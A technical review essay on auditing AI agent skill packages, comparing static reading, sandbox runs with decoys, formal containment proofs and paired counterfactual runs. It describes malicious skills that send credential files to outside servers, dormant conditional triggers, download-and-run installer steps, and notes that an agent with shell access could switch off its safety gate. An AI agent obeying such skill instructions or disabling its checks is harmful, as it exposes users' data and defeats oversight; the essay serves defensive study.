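The harness also affects the outcome, though by varying amounts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harmful skill instructions in *ClawSafety* succeeded 50% of the time in the Nanobot harness, 55% in OpenClaw and 58.3% in NemoClaw. *V3AST-Bench* found bigger differences between harnesses for stronger models, where the same task could lead to harm in one harness and not in another. Weaker models often did harm in all of them. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, giving agents skills raised the rate of unsafe actions, and an extra standing prompt counteracted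 the increase. A skill's author does not control that prompt or the model.

Agents can also fail to carry out a skill's safeguards. In *Skill-Use* (2026), every model tested was better at respecting a skill's prohibitions than at following its full procedures, in both harnesses. A reviewer reading SKILL.md can therefore be somewhat more confident in an instruction like "never upload the original" than in a seven-step routine for removing private data before an upload, though neither is certain to work.

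Whether commands really execute can change what an agent attempts. Taneja and Weber asked an agent to install skills whose documentation contained a step that many organisations forbid, usually downloading code and running it. The agent tried to take such a step for 23 of 53 skills (43%), compared with 4 of 54 in an earlier version of the experiment. When they switched execution off in a pilot, the earlier pattern returned, because the agent spent its few turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation. They had also changed other parts of the experiment, so execution may not explain the whole difference.

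This variation matters less if the instructions are plainly harmful. A skill that tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger is malicious even if every model refuses, and reading is enough to reject it. The difficulty is with instructions that can reasonably be interpreted in several ways, and with harm that comes from the agent's improvisation. In these cases a reader can list possible behaviours but cannot tell from the package how likely each one is. A sandbox run provides one sample from the distribution of behaviours, for one combination of task, model, harness and environment.

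### Files, credentials and stored state

Whether a rule in a skill does harm can depend on what is on the user's computer. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill whose documentation describes ordinary file sorting. A rule in one of the skill's resource files selects files whose names end in .json and sends them for review. JSON is a common text format for data, and many programs use it for settings or login details.

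Suppose one user runs the skill on a folder of photographs, invoices and a file called recipes.json. The skill sorts the folder and sends the recipes for review, which is odd but does little damage. A second user makes the same request in a folder that also holds auth.json, a file of login credentials. The package has not changed, but the same rule now selects the credentials and sends them away.

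A pattern scanner may find nothing in this skill, because the rule need not mention keys, passwords or any familiar network command. A language model may treat organising files and reviewing matches as normal file management. Lan and Xiao conclude that static analysis cannot reliably determine which files the rule touches, or whether a workflow that looks harmless causes harm in use.

The example is partly a case of careless reading, though. The rule is in the package, and an attentive reviewer would ask who reviews the files and why a file organiser singles out .json files. From the text alone, that reviewer could warn that the skill would send off any credential file with a matching name, but could not tell whether the user's folder contains one. The package might also not specify where the files go for "review", for instance if a setting on the user's machine determines the destination.

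A sandbox run has a similar problem. If the test folder contains only photographs, the run will show no harmful behavior. The auditor has to think of adding a file like auth.json, and the best clue that such a file is needed is the rule itself. In Lan and Xiao's method, a language model therefore reads the skill before the run and helps decide which files and fake credentials to prepare.

Files can affect what a skill does, but Lan and Xiao point out that its behaviour also depends on what the user asks for and how the work unfolds over several steps. An agent with persistent memory may act on something it stored weeks earlier, in a session that no reviewer saw. What an agent can access also matters, because an agent told to "share the result with the team" may email forty colleagues if the machine has an email account and do nothing if it doesn't.

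In one respect, reading handles conditions better than running does. A script with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each run tests only one. A reader can examine all ten conditions together and often see at once which combination would be dangerous, but cannot tell which combination applies to a given user.

### Content that arrives during the run

Some skill packages do not contain everything the agent will execute or obey. The referral-link skill that Unit 42 described, for instance, fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's server. Other skills fetch code. Taneja and Weber examined 29,257 ClawHub skills that three scanners and the registry's own language-model judge had all rated clean, and found that 658 of them included a documented step that downloads and executes code.

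Most of these skills came from one publisher, oomol, which repeats the same installation line across its products. The other 152 skills came from 93 publishers and fetched code from 48 domains. A manual check of 100 flagged skills found that the detector had flagged 92 correctly, and it found no sign of malicious intent in any of those 92. Downloading an installer this way is common practice among software companies.

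When a skill downloads an installer, an auditor who has read every file in the skill has not read the code that will run. The auditor can download the installer and read it too, but that review covers only that copy. The server could give a different copy to another visitor, and the publisher can replace the file after the review. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends checking before deployment whether risky skills carry a signature or a fixed version, and treats a missing one as a gap in the safeguards, not as proof that a violation will happen.

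The agent produces other content during the run. If SKILL.md says "write a script that merges the tables", the script does not exist when the reviewer reads the sentence. In one of Taneja and Weber's trials, a skill's documentation consisted of a single command that downloaded and ran an installer. When that command failed, the agent downloaded the installer to a file and displayed its contents. The skill's author had written neither step. Both were sensible precautions, but an agent can also improvise unwanted steps.

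### What a formal proof can establish without a run

An auditor can prove what a skill cannot do instead of predicting what it will do. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to do this that works despite an unpredictable model, unknown files and outside content. It is the best reply to the argument so far, because it responds to most of the obstacles above by setting limits on behaviour instead of forecasting it.

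Metere divides a skill in use into the scripts in its package and the language model, which reads the instructions and everything else in its context. The scripts are programs in known languages, so an analyser can work out their possible effects. Metere does not try to analyse the model. The model can affect the world only by issuing tool calls, so the proof needs to cover only the point at which the harness receives them.

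The property to prove is capability containment. Let D be the set of capabilities that the skill declares, such as reading files or accessing the network, and let caps(τ) be the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in a trace τ. Containment holds if

caps(τ) ⊆ D

for every session that the harness allows. A skill may declare more than it uses, but it may not use more than it declares. Metere combines three methods to establish this.

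The analyser replaces the actual values in a script with summaries of possible values. A file path becomes a pattern that covers all the paths it could be, and a web address becomes a set of possible hosts. The analyser follows these summaries through the script and collects the effects that could result. For loops, it repeats the process until the summaries stop changing, making them coarser if needed to ensure that they do. If it reaches a construct that executes text as code, it includes every possible effect. The result is a set Ê(p) that contains every effect the script p can have on any input. If everything in Ê(p) is within the declaration, no input can make the script exceed the declaration. Because of Rice's theorem, the analyser will also reject some harmless scripts.

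**A typed interface for tool calls.** In programming, a type states what values a function accepts. A refinement type adds a logical condition, for example that a number lies between 0 and 255. Metere gives the function that carries out tool calls the type

{e : tool call | cap(e) ∈ D} → result

where cap(e) is the capability that the call e requires. A type checker verifies that no path through the harness lets other calls pass. The model might misunderstand its instructions or follow an attacker's, and it would make no difference to this guarantee, because a call for an undeclared capability cannot reach the operating system or network.

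The last method searches for unrecorded effects in sessions up to a fixed length, typically about 100 tool calls. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a session in which something changes on the computer without a matching approved call in the log. It either finds such a session or proves that none exists within that length. For longer sessions, the harness compares the log with the actual changes at intervals.

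Metere gives the example of a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. The skill declares network access to one domain and read access to a cache folder, but the script analysis shows that it also writes to the cache. The operator can add this to the declaration or have the script changed, and here chooses to add it. The other two methods then succeed, and the harness no longer requires a person to approve irreversible actions within the declaration.

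If the assumptions hold, such a proof covers every response the model might give, every arrangement of the user's files and every text a server might return, which no number of sandbox runs could do. A skill without network access in D could never upload auth.json, whichever user or model was involved, and the auditor would know this without running it.

These assumptions are demanding because the harness has to intercept every tool call and its own code has to be correct. Claude Code can execute a command embedded in SKILL.md before the model sees the text, so a check on the model's tool calls would not cover that command. This casts doubt on Metere's claim that every harness that uses SKILL.md intercepts every tool call. Taneja and Weber admit that an agent with shell access could switch off their gate by editing the configuration file that installs it.

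Shell access is a further difficulty because the script analysis covers only programs in the package, not shell commands that the model writes during the run. The typed interface checks what capability a tool call requires, so if D includes running shell commands, the interface lets the command through. Neither check covers what the command then does. The method therefore suits skills that need only a few narrow tools, but nearly all the skills in the *Scientific Agent Skills* library that list their tools include a shell.

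There is also a gap between the theorem and Metere's definition of containment, which counts even a request that the harness refuses as part of the trace. The typed interface stops undeclared calls from taking effect but cannot stop the model from making them, so a refused call would still break containment. The methods can support the weaker claim that no undeclared capability takes effect, which is what matters to most users.

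Metere's released software falls well short of the theory. Its script analyser matches text patterns and can miss effects, so the soundness theorem does not apply to it. The software also has no solver and instead tries possible sequences of calls one by one. With the three capabilities of the worked example and 100 calls, that would be 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. Metere, who runs a consultancy and develops the software, reports 53 unit tests and a demonstration skill, but no trial on a collection of malicious skills. The guarantee is so far only a design, and nobody has shown that it works on the skills people actually install.

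### Misuse of a granted permission

Better engineering could remove many of these shortcomings, but some skills that steal data would still pass a perfect containment proof. Suppose that the file organiser declares two capabilities, reading files in the chosen folder and sending files to the publisher's review service. Its description mentions the review service, so neither declaration looks strange. When a user runs it on the folder that contains auth.json, the skill reads the file and sends it to the service, giving the publisher the user's credentials. The proof is still valid because the trace contains only declared capabilities.

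Containment, like BIV's comparison, checks behaviour against what the author declared, not against the capability contract. The upload is contained, but it still violates the contract because sorting a folder does not require sending credentials to anyone.

A narrower declaration would help in some cases. For example, an operator could restrict a photo organiser to image files, so it couldn't read auth.json. But a general file organiser has to read whatever is in the folder, and the review service has to receive some files. Specifying the folder and the server in D would not separate the recipes from the credentials, because both are in the permitted folder and go to the permitted server. Someone would still have to judge what each file is and whether the task requires sending it off the machine.

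Metere acknowledges that an author can declare exactly the capabilities that the misuse requires. He calls this case "loud" because the author has signed a document listing them. This argument is persuasive for a document formatter that declares that it can make payments, but much less so for the file organiser, because an honest competing skill with an online review service would need the same declaration.

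Permitted steps can also be harmful in combination. Taneja and Weber tested their gate, which classifies one command at a time, on three cases in which downloading code and running it were separate commands. The gate classified none of them as running remote code, because no single command both downloaded and ran it. They note that better patterns would not help and that the gate would have to track earlier commands.

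Other misuse involves no capability that a gate could check. The agent can reveal private information in an ordinary message to the user, perhaps in a shared conversation, which Metere says his proof does not cover. A skill can also slant the agent's financial advice towards the publisher's partners, as in Unit 42's case, using only words. Whether that advice is a violation depends on what the publisher promised the skill would do, and neither a list of permissions nor a proof about them settles that question.

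## How tests bring out behaviour that depends on conditions

A sandbox run shows what a skill does under the conditions that happen to hold during the run. Suppose that the document formatter uploads private files only if the draft contains tracked changes, the user asks for a PDF, and the computer holds a folder of cloud credentials. Suppose also that each condition holds in 10% of generic test tasks, independently of the others. A single task then meets all three with a probability of one in a thousand, and the probability that at least one of 20 tasks does so is

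1 − (1 − 0.1³)²⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need roughly 3,000 tasks.

Identifying and creating the conditions takes far fewer test runs. If an auditor notices in the code that the credentials folder matters and adds one to the test machine, the chance that all three conditions occur together in at least one of 20 tasks rises to 18%. Creating two of the conditions raises it to 88%. With all three in place, the only uncertainty is whether the agent follows the skill.

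Real conditions are rarely independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But some conditions are far less common than 10%. For example, a generic task will almost never include a file with one particular name unless someone has a reason to put it there.

### Dormant triggers in public registries

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills from two registries for suspicious patterns. They ran the 4,287 that matched in isolated containers stocked with false credentials, with a limit of 60 seconds, and invoked each skill three to five times with varying inputs. A language model wrote the inputs from the skill's name, description and declared entry points, so the inputs could not be tailored to a condition inside a script. In these runs 762 skills did something suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious.

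Two reviewers then examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates that the study had not confirmed. They found that 93.2% contained triggers that the runs had not activated and another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. The remaining 4.9% were legitimate security tools.

This doesn't mean that the registries held nearly 4,000 more malicious skills. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the dormant triggers would have set off harmful behaviour. Most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious by manual review were benign tools, such as credential managers, and the same may be true of many skills whose suspicious code never ran. The review does show that a quiet run was very weak evidence about these candidates, because the suspicious code in most of them stayed inactive.

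Conditional triggers are probably more common than the confirmed skills suggest. They make up 18.4% of the undocumented behaviours in those skills, but a skill was confirmed only if it misbehaved during a short run. Skills with triggers that are hard to set off were therefore unlikely to be included.

### Both branches of a program

Malware researchers had the same difficulty with ordinary programs long before there were agent skills. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, built a system for Windows programs that made a program take branches it would otherwise have skipped. It worked as follows:

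1. The system labels values that the program reads from outside, such as the date, the contents of a file or the answer to whether a file exists. It follows these values through the program's memory.
2. When the program makes a decision that depends on a labelled value, the system saves a snapshot of the program's state.
3. The program continues until it tries to exit or has run for 20 seconds.
4. The system restores the snapshot, changes the value so that the decision goes the other way, and lets the program continue from there.

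The program may already have copied the value or calculated with it, so the system has to change all the related values too. The new value must also be consistent with the results of earlier checks. Suppose a program reads a whole number *x*, checks that it is greater than 0, and then checks whether it is less than 2. If *x* is 2, the second check fails. To make it succeed without contradicting the first, the system has to set *x* to 1.

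Moser and colleagues tried this on 308 malware samples collected by an antivirus company. In 172 of them, decisions depended on the labelled values. Exploring the alternative branches increased the amount of code covered by more than 10% in 151 samples, about half the set, and more than tripled it in 43. The Blaster worm, for instance, attacks other computers only if the month is August or later and the day is after the 15th, so a run in January would show no attack. The Kriz virus looks for a certain file and, if the file is missing, only copies itself and exits.

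Even so, 42% of the samples had unexplored branches when their total time of 100 seconds ran out. The number of paths can double with each further decision. A program's author can also make a decision depend on a one-way function, a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, so that the system cannot work out which input would lead to the other branch.

The technique might still work for a skill's scripts, but it has no obvious equivalent for the prose in SKILL.md, because a language model doesn't decide whether an instruction applies by comparing two values in memory that a tester could swap. The tester has to change the model's environment instead and see what the model does. Moser and colleagues considered running each program in many different environments but rejected the idea as wasteful of resources, because most changes to an environment don't affect a given program. Testers of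 skills do it anyway, and reduce the waste by reading the skill first to decide which changes are worth trying.

### Runtime Skill Audit

Lan and Xiao designed Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) around this idea and built it for OpenClaw. A language model first reads the skill and a static scanner's findings, then writes a risk profile. The profile lists the agent's tools that the skill may use or influence, sorted into groups such as running commands, handling files, using memory, browsing the web and sending messages. It also records the skill's likely legitimate purpose, the sensitive files or stored state it may touch, and any known attack patterns it resembles. RSA uses the profile only to decide what to test, not to reach a verdict.

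RSA then generates tasks for the risky tools in the profile. Each task contains an ordinary-sounding user request, a list of files and folders to create beforehand, and limits on time and network access. It may also name a script to run. For the file organiser with the .json rule, RSA would add an auth.json file with fake login details to the folder. If a skill relies on the agent's memory, RSA can also create stored memories beforehand.

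Many skills also need an application or account that a sandbox does not have. A skill that steals email would fail at its first step on a machine without email, and its trace would look harmless. RSA therefore supplies substitutes, such as an imitation Gmail command-line tool, which give fixed responses and record what the skill tried to do. These probably work best for skills that misuse an application as soon as they have access to it. A skill that waits for an email with certain contents would show no harmful behaviour unless the imitation happened to return one.

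Lan and Xiao ran RSA on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, with and without its knowledge base of attack patterns, label definitions and lessons from earlier runs. With the knowledge base, RSA caught 44 malicious skills instead of 41 and wrongly flagged 4 benign ones instead of 8.

Differences of three and four skills could easily be due to chance, especially with a language model doing much of the work. The comparison also doesn't show that better tasks were responsible, because RSA uses the knowledge base both to design tasks and to judge traces. The drop in false alarms looks more like an effect on judging, since there is no obvious reason why a task that is better at provoking harm would make a benign skill look more innocent. Some of the knowledge came from running an initial set of 10 skills, and Lan and Xiao don't say whether those were among the 100 test skills. If they were, the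 full version had an unfair advantage.

### Runs that never reach the behaviour

A run that fails early can leave the same clean record as a run of a harmless skill. RSA tries to prevent this confusion with a repair loop. If a run fails before it reaches the intended part of the skill, a language model diagnoses the problem, corrects it and restarts the run, up to a fixed number of attempts. The short list of possible corrections includes rewriting the task, adding missing files, allowing more time or network access, and making a script executable. If the trace still doesn't support a confident judgement, RSA returns "uncertain" instead of "benign".

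A test can fail to bring out a skill's harmful behaviour for many reasons. When Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench, they worded each test request to match the skill's advertised purpose and recorded, where they could, why an expected attack had not appeared. In some runs the agent never invoked the skill. In others a syntax error stopped the script, or the model refused to continue. The researchers knew when an attack was missing because they had specified it themselves, whereas an auditor testing an unknown skill doesn't know whether it contains one.

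One remedy is to give each run a definite target. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a system that runs a skill to test the places static analysis has marked as suspicious. Fixed rules, not a language model, decide the outcome from the recorded events. The system confirms a finding only if execution reaches the suspicious operation and the evidence supports the suspected consequence. The result is "inconclusive" if execution never reaches the operation, the agent refuses, or the time runs out.

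This gives the auditor a measure of coverage. If static analysis marks ten suspicious places and the runs reach seven, the auditor knows which three have not been tested. But the count leaves out any trigger that the analysis missed.

### SkillSentry's decoy environments

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes the planning further. (It is unrelated to a runtime-assurance system of the same name.) SkillSentry first works out the skill's capability contract from its description, the user's inputs and the rules of the environment where it will run. It then reads the package for behaviour that might exceed the contract and turns each suspicion into a test plan. The plan specifies the possible trigger, the expected action, why that action would exceed the contract, and the observable evidence that it was completed. Each part must cite something in the package. A separate language-model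 call checks the citations, and SkillSentry discards plans that the package does not support.

For each remaining plan, SkillSentry prepares two versions of the same starting state. One contains only what the task needs, and the other adds a decoy, which is a fake, monitored resource such as a false credential or a private-looking file. SkillSentry runs the same task in both versions with the skill and, as a control, without it. If the skill does something only in the version with the decoy, the decoy probably triggered it.

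SkillSentry starts with the smallest decoy the plan requires and adds further prerequisites only as it discovers them. Suppose the formatter's script looks for a folder of cloud credentials. SkillSentry creates one containing a marked false key. The trace shows that the script opened the folder but stopped after finding no tracked changes in the draft. If the code also mentions tracked changes, SkillSentry includes them in the next test. It keeps changing the test until the suspected behaviour occurs or neither the code nor the trace supports another change. Finding a trigger with three conditions takes a few rounds instead of thousands of generic tasks, provided all three can be found in the code.

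If a run never reaches the behaviour it was supposed to test, SkillSentry reports the test as unresolved. It reports "no verified violation" only when all required tests have been completed without one.

Touching a decoy is not in itself a violation, since a harmless program might list every file in a folder. The decoy only gives the suspected behaviour an opportunity to happen. In one published case, a skill called oura-briefing was described as deleting temporary files only after the user had confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming, and the skill still deleted files there. Skill Vetter, a language-model reviewer, had accepted the description and judged the skill normal. A second reading could have corrected this mistake, because the script plainly lacked a confirmation step, but the run showed the behaviour without anyone having to trust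 that reading.

A skill called Mission Control is a better example of why decoys are useful. It advertised a read-only dashboard, but an optional setup script made a shared log folder writable by every user of the computer. An ordinary test machine might not have such a folder, so SkillSentry created one, ran the script and observed the change. Because the test ran the script directly, it doesn't show how often an ordinary request would lead an agent to run it. The test of a third skill, EmotionWise, needed no decoy, because the skill read local files and credentials during the ordinary task of scoring the emotions in a text.

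### What happens without guidance or decoys

Li and colleagues also tested versions of SkillSentry with parts removed on MalSkillBench, HarmfulSkillBench (which has only harmful skills) and SkillTrustBench (which has both harmful and benign skills). The recall of four versions was as follows.

| Version | HarmfulSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.5% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
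| Reading only | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Without decoys | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Running only, without guidance from the source | 2% | 8% | 4% |

Runs that were not guided by source analysis found almost nothing, though they raised no false alarms. Li and colleagues explain that unguided tasks rarely satisfy hidden triggers, which fits the low chance of meeting three conditions at once. Another reason may be that SkillSentry normally accepts a violation only if something in the package explains it. If that rule still applied without source analysis, SkillSentry could have rejected harmful behaviour that the runs did produce.

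Removing the decoys lowered the average F1 on the two mixed collections from 96.26% to 85.48%, slightly below the 86.3% for reading alone. Without decoys, the system also had the same recall as reading alone on all three collections. These results suggest that decoys account for most of the improvement from running skills.

These comparisons are less solid than their two decimal places suggest, because Li and colleagues do not state how many skills they used to test the reduced versions. Nearly all the values are multiples of 2% or 4%, which points to a small sample. The figures for the three reduced versions fit a sample of 50 skills from HarmfulSkillBench, and 25 harmful and 25 benign skills from each of the other two benchmarks. For example, the version without decoys had a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 4% and a precision of 95.24% on SkillTrustBench. Catching 20 of 25 harmful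 skills and wrongly flagging 1 of 25 benign ones gives exactly these numbers.

The figures for the full system do not fit such a sample. They are identical to the main results, so the paper seems to compare a full evaluation with a small one. However, it calls a separate test of running costs "the only sampled experiment".

If the sample sizes are as they appear, unguided runs caught 4 of 100 harmful skills, while reading alone caught 80 of 100. That gap is too large to be chance, whatever the exact rates. The effect of decoys is less certain. With only 25 harmful skills, each one changes recall by four percentage points, and the full system might have scored lower on the same small sample. Part of the fall in F1 also comes from false alarms on MalSkillBench, where the false-positive rate rose from 2.33% to 16%. Missing decoys would explain why a test overlooks harmful skills, but they don't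 as easily explain why it would flag more benign ones.

### Reading inside the run

A single run can be much more informative than SkillSentry's unguided tests if the agent has read the skill first. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran each skill once, for up to five minutes, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. They told it to inspect SKILL.md and the accompanying files, create harmless inputs, and try safe activities such as setup checks and dry runs. They also told it to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why. Other language models then judged the skill.

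When those judges were given evidence from the run as well as the skill's text, they caught 63 of 80 malicious skills, up from 54. They wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign skills, down from 21, and F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.85.

However, some of that evidence came from the agent reading the skill. The scoring rules give full weight to actions the agent carried out, but a dangerous command that it found and declined to run can count for almost as much. The agent was also a different model from the judges, which were versions of Qwen, and it was probably more capable. The improvement may be due in part to a more capable model reading the files. Truong-Le and colleagues compared kinds of evidence but not the models reading the files, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

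Lan and Xiao describe a run in which reading supplied nearly all the evidence. A skill called report-brief-sync was presented as a tool for summarising reports. One of its scripts was written to check the text for trigger words, including "archive", and then prepare to send the agent's login file to an outside server. The agent read the script first, recognised what it would do and refused to run it. The trace contains no network request. RSA correctly classed the skill as "harmful blocked", but the run did not show whether the trigger or the upload would have worked.

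Running a skill therefore depends on reading it, because an auditor has to know what to test. Both methods can easily miss the same behaviour. If the reader overlooks a condition, the test plan will not include it, and the run will probably look clean too. The same happens if the condition is not in the package at all, for instance because the publisher's server decides when to send different instructions. The auditor can then only run generic tasks and hope that one of them meets the condition.

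Reading a skill to plan a test is easier than reading it to reach a verdict. The planner only has to suspect that a credentials folder might matter, not decide whether the skill has a good reason to open it. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor has wasted a run, whereas a scanner that acted on it would have wrongly flagged an honest author's skill. A planner can therefore follow up weak evidence that makes pattern scanners unreliable when they base verdicts on it.

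## How an observed action is traced to the skill and judged

When a test reveals a suspicious action, the auditor still has to establish whether the skill caused it and whether the advertised task required it. Suppose the document formatter runs on a machine with a fake cloud key, and the key ends up on an outside server. The trace shows that the key left the machine, but not what the agent would have done on the same task without the formatter.

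### What a single run leaves open

Agents do many things on their own initiative, such as listing folders, opening settings files or installing packages. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) points out that solving a task with a skill loaded doesn't show that the skill helped, because the agent might have solved it anyway. Similarly, a harmful action taken with a skill loaded doesn't show that the skill caused it. In the *When Safe Skills Collide* tests, for example, models complied with a harmful request most often when no skill was installed.

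*Skill or Skip?* (2026) paired runs of the same tasks with skills enabled and disabled. Enabling skills had no clear effect in 78.2% of the 513 pairs, improved the result in 13.5%, and made an otherwise correct run fail in 8.4%. The study used fairly weak models, such as Qwen3-8B, so these shares may differ for current agents.

A skill can also change the agent's actions while the outcome stays the same. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with a skill and once without. The share of software tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points on average with the skill, but the paired traces differed in 696 places. In 112 of these, the agent with the skill wrote to a file that the other agent never touched. An auditor looking for side effects therefore has to compare actions, because comparing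 results would miss most of them.

Chance may account for many of the 696 differences, because Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once. They call their result a descriptive contrast, not a causal estimate. Comparing two runs without the skill would have shown how much the traces differ by chance.

### Four runs and their differences

Li and colleagues run each SkillSentry task four times, once with the skill and once without it in both the ordinary environment and the one with the decoy. The agent, the budget and the rest of the starting state stay the same. For each run, SkillSentry records the tool calls, their targets and results, and what changed on the machine.

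Let E(ord, 1) be the set of completed effects in the ordinary environment with the skill, and E(ord, 0) the set without it. E(dec, 1) and E(dec, 0) are the corresponding sets in the environment with the decoy. The effects that appear only with the skill are then

Δord = E(ord, 1) \ E(ord, 0)

Δdec = E(dec, 1) \ E(dec, 0)

and the effects that also depend on the decoy are Δdec \ Δord. Two effects cancel only if they match in operation, target, outcome and final state. For the formatter, the four runs might look like this:

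| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reads draft, writes copy | Reads draft, downloads style file, writes copy |
| With a false cloud key | Reads draft, lists key folder, writes copy | Reads draft, lists key folder, downloads style file, uploads key, writes copy |

Here Δord contains only the download, and Δdec contains the download and the upload. Listing the key folder appears in neither because the agent also does it without the formatter, even though it looks suspicious. Only the upload depends on both the skill and the decoy.

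The control run is useful only if the agent could have performed the action without the skill. Mission Control, the dashboard skill, used a script in its own package to make a shared log folder writable by everyone. When SkillSentry repeated the setup without the skill, the script was absent and the permissions stayed the same, so the control run added almost nothing to the observation that the script had changed them.

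How the auditor withholds the skill also affects the comparison. *SkillJuror* (2026) rebuilds the same workspace for each run and changes only the skill. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) leaves the skill installed and tells the agent not to open it. It warns that the wording of this instruction affects whether the comparison is valid. An agent told to avoid certain files may become more cautious about others, so removing the skill is the cleaner control.

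If the agent can't do the task without the skill and gives up after one step, nearly everything it does in the run with the skill will show up as a difference between the two runs, including the ordinary work. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026), which uses paired runs to improve skills, stops drawing on a control run that is too incoherent to serve as a reference and waits for a more informative pair.

The differences above also contain only what a skill adds. One of the skills Zhou and colleagues tested ended with an instruction to commit and document the work. The agent stopped there and skipped the checks it had run without the skill, and the share of tests passed fell from 100% to 80%. None of their five detectors flagged the change. The auditor has to look at the opposite difference, E(ord, 0) \ E(ord, 1), to find a skill that makes an agent skip a backup or a safety check.

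### Why leaks call for a comparison between runs

Some rules can be checked on one trace at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file." A single run in which a network write follows a file read breaks this rule, whatever happens in other runs. The paper calls such a rule a trace property and represents it as the set of all traces that obey it. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

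Rules about information leaks often can't be checked against a single trace, because the leak shows only in how two traces differ. Suppose the formatter downloads style number 7 if the computer has a folder of cloud credentials and style number 3 if it doesn't. Either trace alone shows an ordinary download of a style file, but the publisher sees which file each user requests and so learns which users have cloud credentials.

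Clarkson and Schneider call a rule of this kind a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of the members. One of their examples, observational determinism, requires the following of every two traces t and t′ of a system:

if t and t′ start in states that look the same to an outsider, then t and t′ look the same to that outsider throughout.

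The formatter breaks this rule because the publisher receives different requests from two starting states that differ only in a folder the publisher can't see. Two traces are enough to show the violation, but no single trace could show it. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) makes the same point about information flow in general.

SkillSentry makes this comparison possible because its two environments differ in the hidden decoy, and an outsider can see the requests sent from each. If the formatter had sent the false key itself, the marker in the key would have revealed the leak in one trace. The comparison is needed when a skill sends something that depends on the secret rather than the secret itself.

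Observational determinism is too strict for most agents, because two runs of a language model can produce different visible outputs even when the secret is the same. A weaker rule could require only that the same outputs remain possible whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that obeys this rule by outputting 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. But if it makes each of the three choices equally often, the output equals the secret in two-thirds of runs, and anyone who watches enough runs can work the secret out. An auditor therefore has to compare how often an agent takes each action under different secrets.

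### Chance differences and the number of repetitions

Suppose that an agent opens a certain settings file in 30% of runs, whether or not the formatter is installed. The probability that it opens the file in the run with the skill and leaves it alone in the control is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21

In 21% of single pairs, the file would be opened only in the run with the formatter, so the formatter would seem to have caused an action it had no influence on. In another 21%, the file would be opened only in the control run. Using four runs doesn't remove the problem. The chance that the action appears in Δdec but not in Δord is 0.21 × 0.79, so the decoy would seem to have provoked it in about 17% of tests.

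The auditor could run the pair three times and attribute the action to the skill only if it appears with the skill and not without it every time. That cuts false attributions from 21% to 0.21³, or 0.9%. But this rule misses many real effects. If the formatter raised the rate of the action from 30% to 90%, a single pair would show this pattern 63% of the time, and all three pairs would show it only 25% of the time.

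Comparing rates uses the same runs better. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the rate without the skill and p₁ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent alone acts in 30% of runs, the numbers are roughly as follows.

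| Rate with the skill | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 60% | 40 |
| 50% | 90 |
| 40% | 350 |

(The approximation is poor for very small samples, and an exact test would need somewhat more than seven runs.)

Studies of agent performance report numbers of similar size, although they measure scores rather than single actions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement in a benchmark score takes about nine runs per agent, and that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, on a single programming task, detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, while telling agents apart took 39 to 113. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration seemed to gain 0.300 points on a task, but the gain was 0.000 when the comparison was repeated.

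An agent asked to format a document will hardly ever send a login file to an unknown server on its own. If it does so once in 1,000 runs, testers who compare a single pair of runs will wrongly blame the skill about once in 1,000 tests. Repetition matters most for actions that agents often take anyway, such as reading settings or deleting temporary files. SkillSentry replayed the suspicious step in the Oura and Mission Control cases. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would not be enough to detect a modest change in how often an agent takes a common action.

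### What the task permits

The downloaded style file remains in the formatter's differences although it is harmless. To remove it, the auditor compares the differences with the capability contract. If C is the set of effects that the contract allows, the possible violations are

V = (Δord ∪ Δdec) \ C

For the formatter, C contains reading the draft, downloading a style file from the publisher and writing the copy, so V contains only the upload of the key. A skill can't expand C by requesting more permissions, because a permission counts only if the task needs it.

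A drawback of SkillSentry is that a language model has to decide what the task needs. A description like "Formats documents" doesn't specify whether the formatter may read the user's address book to fill in a letterhead or save a copy elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested SkillSentry with several models and found that its scores varied more on SkillTrustBench than on MalSkillBench. They conclude that interpreting the contract is the stage most sensitive to the choice of model.

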